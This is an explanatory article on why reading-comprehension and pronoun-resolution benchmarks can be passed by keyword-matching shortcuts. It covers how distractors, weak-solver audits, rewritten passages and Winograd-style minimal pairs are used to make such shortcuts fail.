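# Benchmark Questions That Cannot Be Answered by Keyword Matching: Distractors, Paired Items and Tests of Reference Resolution

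## How a correct answer can come from a shortcut

A reading-comprehension test gives a computer system a passage and a question about it, then compares the system's answer with one a person supplied. Researchers gather thousands of these items into a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing systems. A high score is not reliable evidence that a system understood what it read, though researchers tend to treat it that way. If a question begins with "When" and the passage contains only one date, a program can return that date and be right without working out what the question is about.

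A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on many test items without requiring the ability the test is supposed to measure. To make shortcuts fail, some benchmark builders plant false dates and names in the passage, pair questions that differ in one word, or keep the question's vocabulary out of the passage.

### Reference and coreference

The date-picking program skips reference resolution, which means working out which person, thing or event an expression refers to. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with an invented news item about Victoria Chen, the finance chief of a company called Megabucks Banking, who is later referred to as "her", "the 38-year-old" and "she". Linguists say that expressions like these, which refer to the same thing, corefer, and they call the relation coreference. Names need resolving too, since "Washington"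 may be a state, a city or a president. Sometimes a reference can be resolved only with knowledge of the world, as in the sentence pairs known as Winograd schemas. In one pair, "they" refers to councillors when the sentence says "they feared violence" and to demonstrators when it says "they advocated violence".

Jurafsky and Martin remark that a system answering a question about Marie Curie must know who "she" is in the sentence "She was born in Warsaw". A careful reader does need to know this, but a program can answer correctly without it if Warsaw is the only city in the passage.

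### How the tests keep score

*SQuAD*, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), is one of the most widely used tests of this kind. It contains 107,785 questions that paid online workers wrote about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. The system must find each answer in the passage, where it is always a span, an unbroken stretch of words.

Two scores are standard. Exact match is the percentage of answers that are identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for words shared with the reference. Suppose the reference answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the system returns "monsoon trough". Without the article, the reference has four words. Both returned words are among them, so precision (the share of the returned words that are in the reference) is 1. Recall (the share of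 the reference words that the system returned) is 2/4. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, here 2 × 1 × 0.5 / 1.5, or 0.67, while exact match is zero. When an item has several reference answers, the highest F1 counts, and the benchmark score is the average over all items. In 2016, people scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the mismatches to nonessential phrases like "movement of".

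*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) states that systems passed the human F1 score of 91.22 on version 1.1 of the test in September 2018 and reached 95.38 in 2020. F1 does not depend on how a system found its answer, so these scores cannot show whether the system resolved any references.

This is a problem of validity, the degree to which a test score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) treats validity as whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes another account, which Messick proposed in 1989 and Kane later refined. On that account, validity depends on the evidence and assumptions that connect a measurement with its interpretation. The second account is more useful here because it is easy to name the doubtful assumption,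 which is that no shortcut would have produced the same answers.

### One question, two routes

A question's answer type is the kind of thing it asks for, such as a date, a person or a city. Type matching means choosing a candidate because it has the right type, and this shortcut works best when the passage contains few such candidates. *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from SQuAD: "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?" The passage contains only one expression of time, November 2014, and a system that received only the word "When" answered correctly.

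Rajpurkar and colleagues attribute the ease of questions with dates as answers to the fact that a passage usually contains only a few plausible dates or numbers. Their simple statistical model scored 72.1% F1 when the answer was a date and 46.5% when it was a common noun phrase such as "property damage". Humans scored 93.9% and 88.3%, a much smaller gap.

Having more candidate answers does not always prevent a shortcut. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe, 2017) discusses the question "When did building activity occur on St. Kazimierz Church?", which comes with a passage about Warsaw. One sentence in the passage mentions building activity in many palaces and churches. A later sentence lists three of the best examples, each with years in brackets: Krasiński Palace (1677–1683), Wilanów Palace (1677–1696) and St. Kazimierz Church (1688–1692).

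A reader can find the answer by connecting the two sentences. The "examples" are examples of the building activity, and the church is one of them, so the bracketed years must be the years of its construction. A shortcut gives the same answer without this reasoning. The word "when" limits the answer to a date, which leaves three candidates. Choosing the one directly after "St. Kazimierz Church", a phrase that also appears in the question, gives 1688–1692, which is correct. Choosing a candidate because it is near words from the question is word matching. Weissenborn and colleagues describe the combination of word matching and type matching as a single heuristic, and they designed a deliberately simple system called FastQA around it.

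Questions that involve pronouns can also be answered by a shortcut. In *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022) point out that a system can extract the right information by a wrong process. They give the example of a question about where the person who wrote a book on Machiavelli was born. The passage names the writer, Leo Strauss, and adds that "he" was born in Germany. A system can reach the answer by working out who "he" is, or by picking whichever of the two countries in the passage is closer to the word "born".

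### Rewriting the passage

The Warsaw question can stay as it is if the passage changes. Here is a version in which the rule fails:

> Between 1688 and 1692 workmen turned a Warsaw residence into a church for the Benedictine nuns whom Queen Marie Casimire had brought to Poland. Wilanów Palace took much longer (1677–1696). Work on Krasiński Palace (1677–1683) ended before the nuns moved into St. Kazimierz Church.

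The date nearest the church's name is now 1677–1683, seven words away, and the phrase "building activity" is also nearby. Matching by type and word therefore selects 1677–1683, which is wrong. To find the correct answer, 1688–1692, a reader has to notice that the church in the last sentence is the one the workmen made for the nuns in the first.

The two false dates are different kinds of distractor. A same-type distractor is a false candidate of the same answer type as the correct answer. Wilanów's 1677–1696 is only a same-type distractor, so it just gives a type matcher one more date to guess from. Krasiński's 1677–1683 is a matching distractor, which is a same-type distractor that also stands near words taken from the question, so both shortcuts point to it. The original passage had two same-type distractors, but neither was as close to the church's name as the correct answer was.

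Distractors that match the question also occur in ordinary text. FastQA missed the date of Fresno's record low temperature in a passage that also gives the date of its record high. Other benchmarks include distractors deliberately. For SQuAD 2.0, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, had workers write more than 50,000 questions that the passage does not answer, and required each passage to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty. The passage mentions the treaty without naming it, but names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940 in the same sentence.

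### What a distractor adds, in numbers

Suppose a researcher gives even odds to two possibilities: the system resolves references, or it uses one particular shortcut. Suppose also that a system which resolves references always answers correctly. Let *g* be the chance that the shortcut gives the right answer on the item. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the system resolves references, once it has answered correctly:

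0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*g*) = 1 / (1 + *g*)

If the passage contains only one date, the type matcher always answers correctly, so *g* is 1 and the probability stays at 0.5. If it contains four dates and the type matcher picks one at random, *g* is 1/4 and the probability rises to 0.8. If a matching distractor always makes the shortcut fail, *g* is 0 and the probability is 1, so a correct answer rules that shortcut out.

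| Passage | Shortcut under suspicion | *g* | Probability after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One date | Type matching | 1 | 0.5 |
| Original Warsaw passage, three dates | Type matching | 1/3 | 0.75 |
| Four dates | Type matching | 1/4 | 0.8 |
| Original Warsaw passage | Type and word matching | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rewritten Warsaw passage | Type and word matching | 0 | 1 |

The original Warsaw passage appears twice because its value as evidence depends on which shortcut is suspected. A correct answer is decent evidence that a system isn't looking only at types, but no evidence against a shortcut that uses both types and words.

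A larger test does not make up for weak items either. A thousand correct answers on one-date passages leave the probability at 0.5, while three correct answers on four-date passages raise it to 64/65, or about 0.98, if the guesses are independent.

Real systems are less predictable. In SQuAD 2.0, roughly half of the systems' wrong answers to unanswerable questions were exactly the planted candidate, so planted candidates attract errors, but far from all of them. If a matching distractor misleads the shortcut nine times in ten and the shortcut is otherwise right, a correct answer gives a 0.91 probability that the system resolves references, instead of certainty. Systems that resolve references also make mistakes. If such a system is right on 80% of items, a correct answer on the four-date passage gives a probability of 0.76, and a wrong answer still leaves about one chance in five that the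 system resolves references.

### Shortcuts that nobody planned for

An item rules out only the shortcuts it was built to defeat. The rewritten Warsaw passage still allows other shortcuts, because the correct date comes first and is the only one outside brackets. Suppose the researcher had assigned a probability of 0.5 to reference resolution, 0.25 to "take the nearest date" and 0.25 to "take the first date". A correct answer eliminates the nearest-date rule but not the first-date rule, so the probability of reference resolution rises only to 0.67.

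In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) tested systems on SQuAD passages that ended with an added false sentence, which contained a false answer from a fixed list. These items were built to defeat one shortcut, but *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) points out that a system trained on them can learn two others: the last sentence is unlikely to hold the answer, and the listed false answers are never right.

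Ray Choudhury and colleagues credit a system with human-level competence at a task only if it answers correctly and relies mainly on information that a competent reader would find relevant. It must also keep relying on such information when the texts change in ways that would not trouble that reader.

### The item writer's two duties

Adding false candidates can improve a question, but it spoils the question if one of them is also a correct answer. A writer who wanted a truthful distractor for the Warsaw question might add that builders reconstructed St. Kazimierz Church in 1947–1953, after its destruction in the Second World War. Reconstruction is also building activity on the church, so the question would then have two right answers, and a system that gave the later one would be marked wrong despite having read the passage correctly.

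Existing benchmarks contain many flawed questions. Sugawara and colleagues examined 60 questions from each of 12 benchmarks by hand. They judged 22 of the 60 from NewsQA, a test built on news stories, to be ambiguous. One question asks for the name of a flight, and its only reference answer is "93". The answer "United Airlines Flight 93" is at least as good, but it scores zero on exact match and 0.4 on F1.

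People must also be able to find the answer, or a system's wrong answer shows nothing about shortcuts. Sugawara and colleagues judged 23 of 60 sampled questions unsolvable in QAngaroo, whose passages come from Wikipedia articles that may be unrelated to the question. The usual safeguard is to test the items on people. Jia and Liang count an altered item as valid only if a person would still judge its answer correct, and when they added one false sentence to each passage, human F1 fell from 92.6 to 89.2. A similar drop in a system's score is therefore not evidence of a shortcut. Better writing does not remove this problem, because a false candidate that misleads a program may also mislead a hurried reader. In SQuAD 2.0, about half of people's wrong answers to the unanswerable questions were the planted candidate too.

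## Running weak solvers on existing questions

Researchers can measure how well shortcuts work on a benchmark by running a weak solver, a program that cannot resolve references, on its questions and counting the correct answers. Some weak solvers apply only simple rules. Others are ordinary systems that receive only part of each item, such as the question without its passage or half of the sentence in a Winograd schema.

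The weak solver's accuracy estimates *g*, the chance that a shortcut gives the right answer, averaged over the whole benchmark. This figure means little without a comparison to random guessing, since 41% is below the 50% expected on a test with two options but well above the 10% expected on a test with ten.

### A solver built from two shortcuts

Before they built FastQA, Weissenborn and colleagues turned type matching and word matching into an even simpler system, a bag-of-words model, which averages over words and ignores their order. It gives a score to every stretch of up to ten words in the passage and returns the stretch with the highest score:

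score of a span = type score + context score

To compute the type score, the model takes the question word ("when", "how many") or the noun phrase after "what" or "which" and converts it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for the candidate span and the five words on either side. A small trained network then rates how well the two fit. For "when", a date should score well and the name of a palace badly.

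The context score measures how many of the question's words appear near the candidate. Every word in the passage gets two "word-in-question" features. The binary feature is 1 if the word also occurs in the question and 0 otherwise. The weighted feature gives partial credit to related words and favours question words that are rare in the passage. If only identical words counted, a word that occurs once in the question would get 1 if it occurs once in the passage and 0.2 if it occurs five times. The model averages each feature over the 5, 10 and 20 words on each side of the candidate, then adds up the twelve averages using weights learned in training.

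The Warsaw question shows what the weights are for. If each pair of years counts as one word, three of the five words before 1688–1692 ("St.", "Kazimierz" and "Church") occur in the question, so the binary feature averages 0.6 on the left. None of the five words before the Wilanów date, 1677–1696, occur in the question, but the same three words come right after it, so the feature averages 0.6 on the right. If the model has learned that words on the left matter more, as they do when bracketed dates follow names, it picks the church's date.

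This calculation does not connect pronouns with names, yet the model reached 56.2 F1 and 43.8% exact match on SQuAD's development set, the part of the data researchers use to test models during development. If *g* is 0.438, a correct answer to one randomly chosen SQuAD question raises the probability that a system resolves references from 0.5 to only about 0.70.

FastQA keeps the two features but replaces the averaging with a recurrent network, which processes the words in order. Without the features, it scored 58.2 F1 on the development set, and adding only the binary feature raised this to 71.8. The finished system scored 77.1 on the test set, compared with 77.9 for the best competing single system on the public leaderboard at the time. Most competitors had an extra layer that compared every word of the passage with every word of the question. Weissenborn and colleagues added such a layer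 to FastQA, and its score rose by less than two points.

FastQA is not strictly a weak solver, because a network that processes words in order can learn more than the heuristic, so its score of 77.1 does not measure the share of SQuAD that shortcuts can answer. Weissenborn and colleagues examined a sample of its answers by hand to find out what it had learned. The heuristic covered 44 of 50 correct answers, and applying it directly explained 35 of 55 errors.

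The errors are better evidence than the 44 correct answers, because a careful reader would also have given those answers but would not make the heuristic's mistakes. Some of the other errors involved reference directly. For example, one question asks what position Kurt Debus received at the Launch Operations Center. FastQA missed the answer, "Director", which the passage gives in a sentence that calls the centre "the LOC".

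### Questions cut to their first words

Sugawara and colleagues weakened an ordinary system by shortening the questions. For the benchmarks in the table below, they trained BiDAF, a leading reading-comprehension system of 2017, on complete questions and tested it on only the first four, two or one words of each. The question about the Sony hack became "When did hackers get", "When did" or "When".

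| Benchmark | Full question (F1) | Four words | Two words | One word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| NewsQA | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| WikiHop | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |

The questions in WikiHop, the part of QAngaroo that was tested, are database entries with a blank, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England". The first word names the relation, which gives away the answer type, so BiDAF scored almost as well without the person's name.

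Type matching alone is much less effective on SQuAD. Only 10 of the 60 SQuAD questions that Sugawara and colleagues read by hand had a single candidate answer, so the Sony question, where "When" was enough, is not typical. The bag-of-words model did well because it combined type matching with word matching. BiDAF's scores on the truncated questions are probably somewhat low, though, because it had never trained on questions of one or two words.

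Sugawara and colleagues separately tested word matching. For each question, they found the sentence in the passage that shared the most words with it, after dropping common words and reducing the rest to their stems. SQuAD passages average about five sentences, and this one sentence contained the answer to 76.3% of the questions. BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on those questions and 66.4 on the others. When the researchers deleted the rest of the passage, its score on the first group rose slightly, to 82.8. In WikiHop, the most similar sentence contained the answer only 4.2% of the time, so that dataset's weakness lies almost entirely in answer types.

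They then used both tests to split each benchmark into a hard and an easy subset. A question was hard if BiDAF scored zero when given only its first two words and the answer was not in the passage sentence most similar to the question. The rest were easy. The hard subset made up 15.7% of SQuAD. BiDAF's F1 was 45.2 on that subset and 2.6 on WikiHop's hard subset.

These drops are less dramatic than they look, because the system being tested had also helped to choose the questions. BiDAF performed nearly the same on WikiHop with two words as with the full question, so most of the questions it failed with two words were bound to be ones it also failed with the full question.

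Reading the questions gives a more independent check. Among the valid SQuAD questions in the sample, word matching was enough for 59% of the easy ones and 22% of the hard ones, and hard questions more often needed background knowledge. But hard questions did not need reference resolution more often. A reader had to connect coreferring expressions across sentences or clauses in 4 of 22 easy questions and 4 of 23 hard ones. Keeping only the questions that a weak solver fails is therefore not enough to build a test of reference resolution.

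Sugawara and colleagues advised against deleting the easy questions because deletion can introduce new biases. They wanted question writers to keep the two heuristics in mind from the start. Other benchmark builders have automated the deletion through a procedure called adversarial filtering.

### Two paragraphs, one of them unnecessary

*HotpotQA*, a 2018 benchmark, was meant to force systems to combine information. Its questions are "multi-hop", meaning a reader should need facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs to answer them. In the distractor setting, the system receives those two paragraphs and eight others. The builders chose the eight with TF-IDF, a formula that measures how many words two texts share and gives more weight to rare words.

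Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, tested whether the questions require both paragraphs. One asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala protects. A reader is meant to first learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos, then from another that people used to call them pygmy chimpanzees. This tests reference resolution because the reader has to work out which animal the description refers to.

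The other eight paragraphs let a system answer the question without knowing anything about the reserve. They describe nature reserves, parks, islands and a French commune, so a system that looks for an animal with a former name finds only the bonobo. TF-IDF selected these paragraphs because they share words with the question, and most of the question's distinctive words come from the reserve's name, so it selected many places and no other animals.

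To count such questions, Min and colleagues built a solver that cannot combine paragraphs. It uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and works in three steps:

1. It receives the question with one paragraph at a time, and never two together.
2. For each paragraph it produces an answer and a score for the possibility that the paragraph contains no answer.
3. It returns the answer from the paragraph where that "no answer" score is lowest.

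This solver reached 67.08 F1 on the validation set. The best system on the leaderboard in March 2019, which had all ten paragraphs, reached 69.76 on the hidden test set. People also scored only slightly lower with less text. On 200 bridge questions, in which one paragraph leads to the other through a shared person or thing, they scored 87.37 F1 with all ten paragraphs and 82.06 when the researchers withheld one of the two needed ones.

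Min and colleagues then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

- 27 really needed both paragraphs.
- 35 had distractors that were too weak, mostly because too few candidates had the right type. One asks what government position the woman who played Corliss Archer in a certain film held, and only one actress in the ten paragraphs held any such position.
- 26 contained a redundant clue. A question describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company had only one founder.
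- 8 were simple questions that one sentence answers.
- 4 had wrong or ambiguous reference answers.

Better distractors could repair the 35, but not the 26, because no false paragraph gives Kaiser Ventures a second founder.

Min and colleagues tried to select harder distractors automatically. For each question, they took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs most similar to it by TF-IDF, ran their solver on all of them, and kept the eight it scored as most likely to contain the answer. In a second version, they first limited the 50 to paragraphs about the same type of entity as the two paragraphs needed to answer the question.

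| Distractors in the test | F1 after training on original distractors | F1 after training on new distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 67.08 | 59.12 |
| New | 46.84 | 60.10 |
| New, same entity type | 40.73 | 58.42 |

The first column shows a drop of 20 points, or 26 when the types match. The second column shows that the solver recovered most of this loss after training on questions with the new kind of distractor. It scored about 60 while still handling one paragraph at a time. The new distractors had lowered the score of the solver as originally trained, but most of the questions could still be answered from a single paragraph. Anyone who repairs a benchmark this way should retrain the weak solver on the repaired questions before reporting the drop.

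Guessing may explain part of what is left. Min and colleagues point out that a solver could do well by choosing at random among two or three candidates of the right type, but they did not test this strategy.

### Removing evidence from current models

Language models can still answer most HotpotQA questions when part of the evidence is missing. *REALHOP* (Tao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.7 Max on 300 of the questions, with and without the supporting sentences from one of the needed articles. Removing those sentences lowered average accuracy from 81.2% to 69.7%. Removing a similar amount of irrelevant text left accuracy at 81.5%, so losing the evidence had an effect, but a modest one. When a model had answered correctly with the full text, removing one piece of the evidence made it fail only 16.6% of the time.

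The models may have remembered the answer rather than used type matching, since HotpotQA comes from Wikipedia, which all three have surely trained on. The deletion test can show that a model answers without the evidence, but not how it does so.

Tao and colleagues also tried to repair 790 questions from *MuSiQue*, a benchmark whose questions chain two to four facts. They replaced the names with invented ones so that systems could not rely on memory, rewrote some of the facts, and added complete false paths to other answers. In their example, Evan Hale's son wrote *Winter Letters*, which is in the Harbor Museum, and Evan Hale's nephew wrote *Cedar Pages*, which is in the West Museum. A system that looks for a manuscript in a museum now finds two and has to work out which relative the question means. The bonobo question would likewise need a second animal with a former name and a second reserve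 that protects that animal.

After the repair, removing a piece of evidence made the models fail 94.4% of the time, compared with 27.4% on the original questions. With the full text, the models could still answer most questions, with accuracies between 68.5% and 83.5%. Between 64% and 70% of their wrong answers were the ones the false paths were designed to produce.

A smaller experiment on 73 questions shows how much each part of the repair contributed. The failure rate after deletion was 23.3% on the original questions, 57.9% with invented names and rewritten facts, and 91.3% once the false paths were also added. So the false paths contributed about half of the improvement. They also worked much better than the paragraphs that Min and colleagues selected, probably because each false path offers a full alternative chain, not just text that resembles the question.

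### Answering from the options alone

Many tests of language models have no passage, only a question and a list of options. The distractors are then the wrong options, and auditors can hide the question from the solver. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question.

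On *MMLU*, a widely used exam-style test with four options, the model scored 39%, where guessing gives 25%. On *MMLU-Pro*, a harder version with ten options, it scored 41%, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro. These lowered the score expected from guessing but made the right option easier to recognise, presumably because the machine-written options have something in common. A distractor therefore needs to be the right type of answer without being recognisable as a distractor.

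### A system may read even when it could cheat

An audit counts the questions that a shortcut can answer. It doesn't show whether any other system answers them that way.

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested this distinction on natural language inference (NLI), in which a system decides whether one sentence (the premise) makes another (the hypothesis) true, makes it false or leaves it open. In *SNLI*, a large collection of such pairs, the wording of the hypothesis often gives away the answer. A model that received only the hypothesis was right on 70% of the items, compared with 91% for a model that received both sentences.

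Srikanth and Rudinger took items that a weak solver had answered correctly and rewrote the premise so that the right answer changed. In one item, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she is in a green field, which makes the hypothesis false. In the new premise the ox carries her through the Sahara, which makes it true. A model that uses only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before, which is now wrong.

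The model that received both sentences was right on 76% to 90% of the rewritten SNLI items for five of the six possible changes of answer, but on only 42% for the sixth, from "open" to "true". So the model mostly used the premise, even though it had trained on data that rewarded ignoring it. The wording of the hypothesis may still have misled it on that sixth kind of item.

Results from recent language models are even harder to interpret, because a model given only part of an item can try to reconstruct the rest. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave twelve models only the answer options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on *ARC*, a school science test that usually has four options. The researchers then read a sample of the reasoning that several models wrote before answering. Some of it was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it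 was the "messiest" number, but the models often guessed what the question was and answered that. On ARC, these guesses matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time when the model picked the right option and 9% of the time when it picked a wrong one.

Working out a missing question from four options takes knowledge of science, which ARC is meant to test, so it is odd to count this as cheating. The models may also have seen the test before, and Balepur and colleagues could not rule this out. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing tool that takes the problem into account by reporting a shortcut only if models choose the right option without the question and also guess the question wrongly.

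### A weak solver may fail where another would succeed

A weak solver's low score does not prove that a benchmark has no shortcuts. SQuAD is an example. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, tested five benchmarks with solvers that received only the question or only the passage, and judged SQuAD to be one of the better-constructed ones. The four small language models in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) also did poorly without the passage, answering between 2.4% and 5.8% of SQuAD's questions correctly.

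Yet the bag-of-words model answered 43.8% of SQuAD questions exactly right. The results are consistent because word matching compares the question with the passage, so a solver given only one of them cannot do it.

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built an extreme case by adding one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis. When the premise contained code word A, the answer was "true" if the hypothesis contained B, "false" if it contained F and "open" if it contained D. The other code words worked in the same way. Neither code word alone reveals anything about the answer, so they don't help a solver that receives only one of the sentences. A solver that receives both can score 100% without understanding either sentence.

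They found a version of this in the unaltered data. A solver that received only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the items the first solver failed. One hypothesis is "The young boy is crying", and the last noun of its premise is "camera". No person could answer from that, but children near cameras in SNLI tend to be smiling, and the solver correctly answered that the hypothesis was false.

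A solver's training matters as much as the input it receives. Chandak and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone after training, but only 23% when simply asked to choose. *GoldenSwag*, a corrected version of the commonsense test *HellaSwag*, has fewer items that models can answer from the options alone when simply asked. Yet they found that a trained solver scored 93% on *GoldenSwag* and 87% on *HellaSwag*, so by this measure the correction had made the test worse.

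Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, therefore recommend training the weak solver on the benchmark's own test questions. They divide the test into five parts, train a text-only model on four, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been scored. They applied this method to tests about images and videos, without giving the model the images or videos. Before training, the model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice questions of *VSI-Bench*, a test of spatial understanding in videos, and 24.2% on *MMStar*, whose builders had selected questions that need the image. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and 5.4 on MMStar, a difference that the untrained scores did not show. VSI-Bench generates its questions from templates, and its answers follow patterns that a model can learn without the video. For instance, some objects tend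 to come first in questions about the order in which objects appear.

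## Pairs of sentences that differ in one word

A weak solver can reveal only the shortcuts it uses. Test builders can also write items in minimal pairs, which are two items that differ in one or two words and have different correct answers. A whole class of shortcuts, including ones nobody has thought of, must then fail on one item of every pair.

The best-known minimal pairs are Winograd schemas. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them in 2010 as a test of machine understanding that would be harder to game than the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. He named them after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contains the sentences about the councillors and the demonstrators.

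### Six conditions

The standard example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but changing "large" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The trophy and the suitcase are both objects that can be large or small, so the wrong one is a same-type distractor. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a system receives one of the two sentences, picked at random, and chooses which of the two candidates the pronoun refers to.

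Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, list six conditions that a schema has to meet:

1. The two sentences are identical except for one or two words.
2. Both contain two noun phrases and a pronoun.
3. On a natural reading, the pronoun refers to a different noun phrase in each sentence.
4. Knowing what kind of thing a word can describe is not enough to find the answer. This excludes "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", with "carcinogenic" in the other version, because pills cannot be pregnant and women cannot be carcinogenic.
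5. Knowing which words often occur together is not enough either. This excludes "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", with "slow" in the other version, because "racecar" and "fast" tend to appear together.
6. Both sentences sound natural and are easy to understand, ideally so easy that a reader would not notice the ambiguity.

Condition 4 rules out a form of type matching. Condition 5 rules out word association, which differs from word matching because the link between the words comes from other texts rather than the item itself.

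### Why one changed word defeats so many shortcuts

The rule "choose the nearest noun before the pronoun" gives "suitcase" in both trophy sentences, which is correct when the last word is "small" and wrong when it is "large".

Any rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences, because they are otherwise identical. The correct answers differ, so the rule gets exactly one right, whether it is as simple as "choose the subject" or too complicated to describe. On a test that contains one random sentence from each pair, every such rule has an expected score of 50%, the same as flipping a coin.

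This argument does not apply to rules that use the changed word. In the racecar pair, the rule "choose the noun that appears more often with the changed word" gives the racecar for "fast" and probably the school bus for "slow", and both answers are correct. Pairing therefore cannot replace conditions 4 and 5, which are much harder to check because nobody can list all the associations a system has learned from its training text.

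The table shows what the second sentence adds. It again starts from even odds that a system resolves references. After a correct answer, the probability that it does is 1 / (1 + *g*), where *g* is the chance that a shortcut gives the right answer.

| Shortcut under suspicion | *g*, one sentence | Probability after a correct answer | *g*, both sentences | Probability after two correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
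| Nearest noun | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin flip | 1/2 | 0.67 | 1/4 | 0.8 |
| Word association (racecar pair) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

A long test that uses only one sentence from each pair can still detect a system that follows the nearest-noun rule, because that system will score near 50%. Testing both sentences helps most with systems that score well but not perfectly, since it shows whether the changed word affected their answers.

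### From chance to 90%

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote most of the published schemas in the summer of 2010. He worked an hour a day and produced about three schemas an hour. Many promising sentences turned out to be unusable. One began "Tom's books are full of mistakes" and then described "them" as either foolish or worthless. It broke condition 5 because "foolish mistake" is a much more common phrase than "foolish book". The collection eventually grew to 150 schemas, and most researchers report scores on a fixed set of 273 sentences from it, referred to below as the original set.

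The challenge ran as a contest only once, at an AI conference in 2016. The organisers used 60 unpaired pronoun problems because these were easier to collect. The best of the six systems scored 58%. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020) credits a 2018 program with the first better-than-chance score on the whole original set, 57.1%. Even that was a thin margin on such a small test. If ten programs guessed at random, the best of them would score above 55% more than a third of the time.

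Systems built on large language models then reached 72.5% in May 2019 and 90.1% in November 2019, after additional training on similar problems.

In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that engineers would find "clever tricks" for the narrow problem of Winograd schemas without making progress on understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis, now say that Hofstadter was right and that solving the schemas is no substitute for commonsense reasoning. A score of 90.1% does not answer the narrower question of whether the systems resolve the pronouns in these sentences.

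### A larger and looser collection

The November 2019 result came from *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019). The researchers had online workers write pairs of sentences. Each pair had to contain a word from a randomly chosen how-to article, and its two sentences had to share at least 70% of their words. A blank replaced the pronoun. Three other workers checked each sentence, and 53,000 of the 77,000 passed. The researchers then used a language model to filter out sentences with statistical clues to the answer, and drew the test questions from the rest. WinoGrande contains about 44,000 sentences, most of them for training.

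People scored 94.0% on WinoGrande. The best model, RoBERTa-large, a 2019 successor to BERT, scored between 59.4% and 79.1%, depending on how much of the training data it received. Training it on WinoGrande also raised the record on the original Winograd schemas to 90.1%. The training may have taught it something general about pronouns, or the original schemas may have been easier than they looked. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that the new records might overstate what the models could do.

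The filter often removed one sentence of a pair and kept the other, which made the test easier. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, found only 284 complete pairs among the 1,267 sentences of the development set. Their retrained RoBERTa-large scored 78.3% on the whole set but 71.5% on the complete pairs, which implies about 84% on the unpaired sentences.

### Credit only for the whole pair

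Elazar and colleagues recommended a stricter way of scoring. A group score is the lowest score that a system gets on any item in a group of related items:

group score = min(score on item 1, score on item 2, …)

If each answer scores 1 or 0 and a Winograd pair receives the lower of its two scores, a system gets credit only when it resolves both sentences correctly. Random guessing has a 50% chance of success on each sentence and a 25% chance on the pair. A rule that ignores the changed word drops from 50% to zero because it gives both sentences the same answer.

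On the original set, RoBERTa-large scored 89.7% on single sentences and 79.4% on pairs. If its errors were spread at random, it would get both sentences right in 0.897², or 80.5%, of pairs. Scoring by pairs therefore explains most of the ten-point drop, and the drop alone is not a sign of shortcuts.

The model answered both sentences correctly in 108 of the 136 pairs and only one correctly in the other 28. In each of those 28 pairs, it chose the same candidate for both sentences even though the decisive word had changed.

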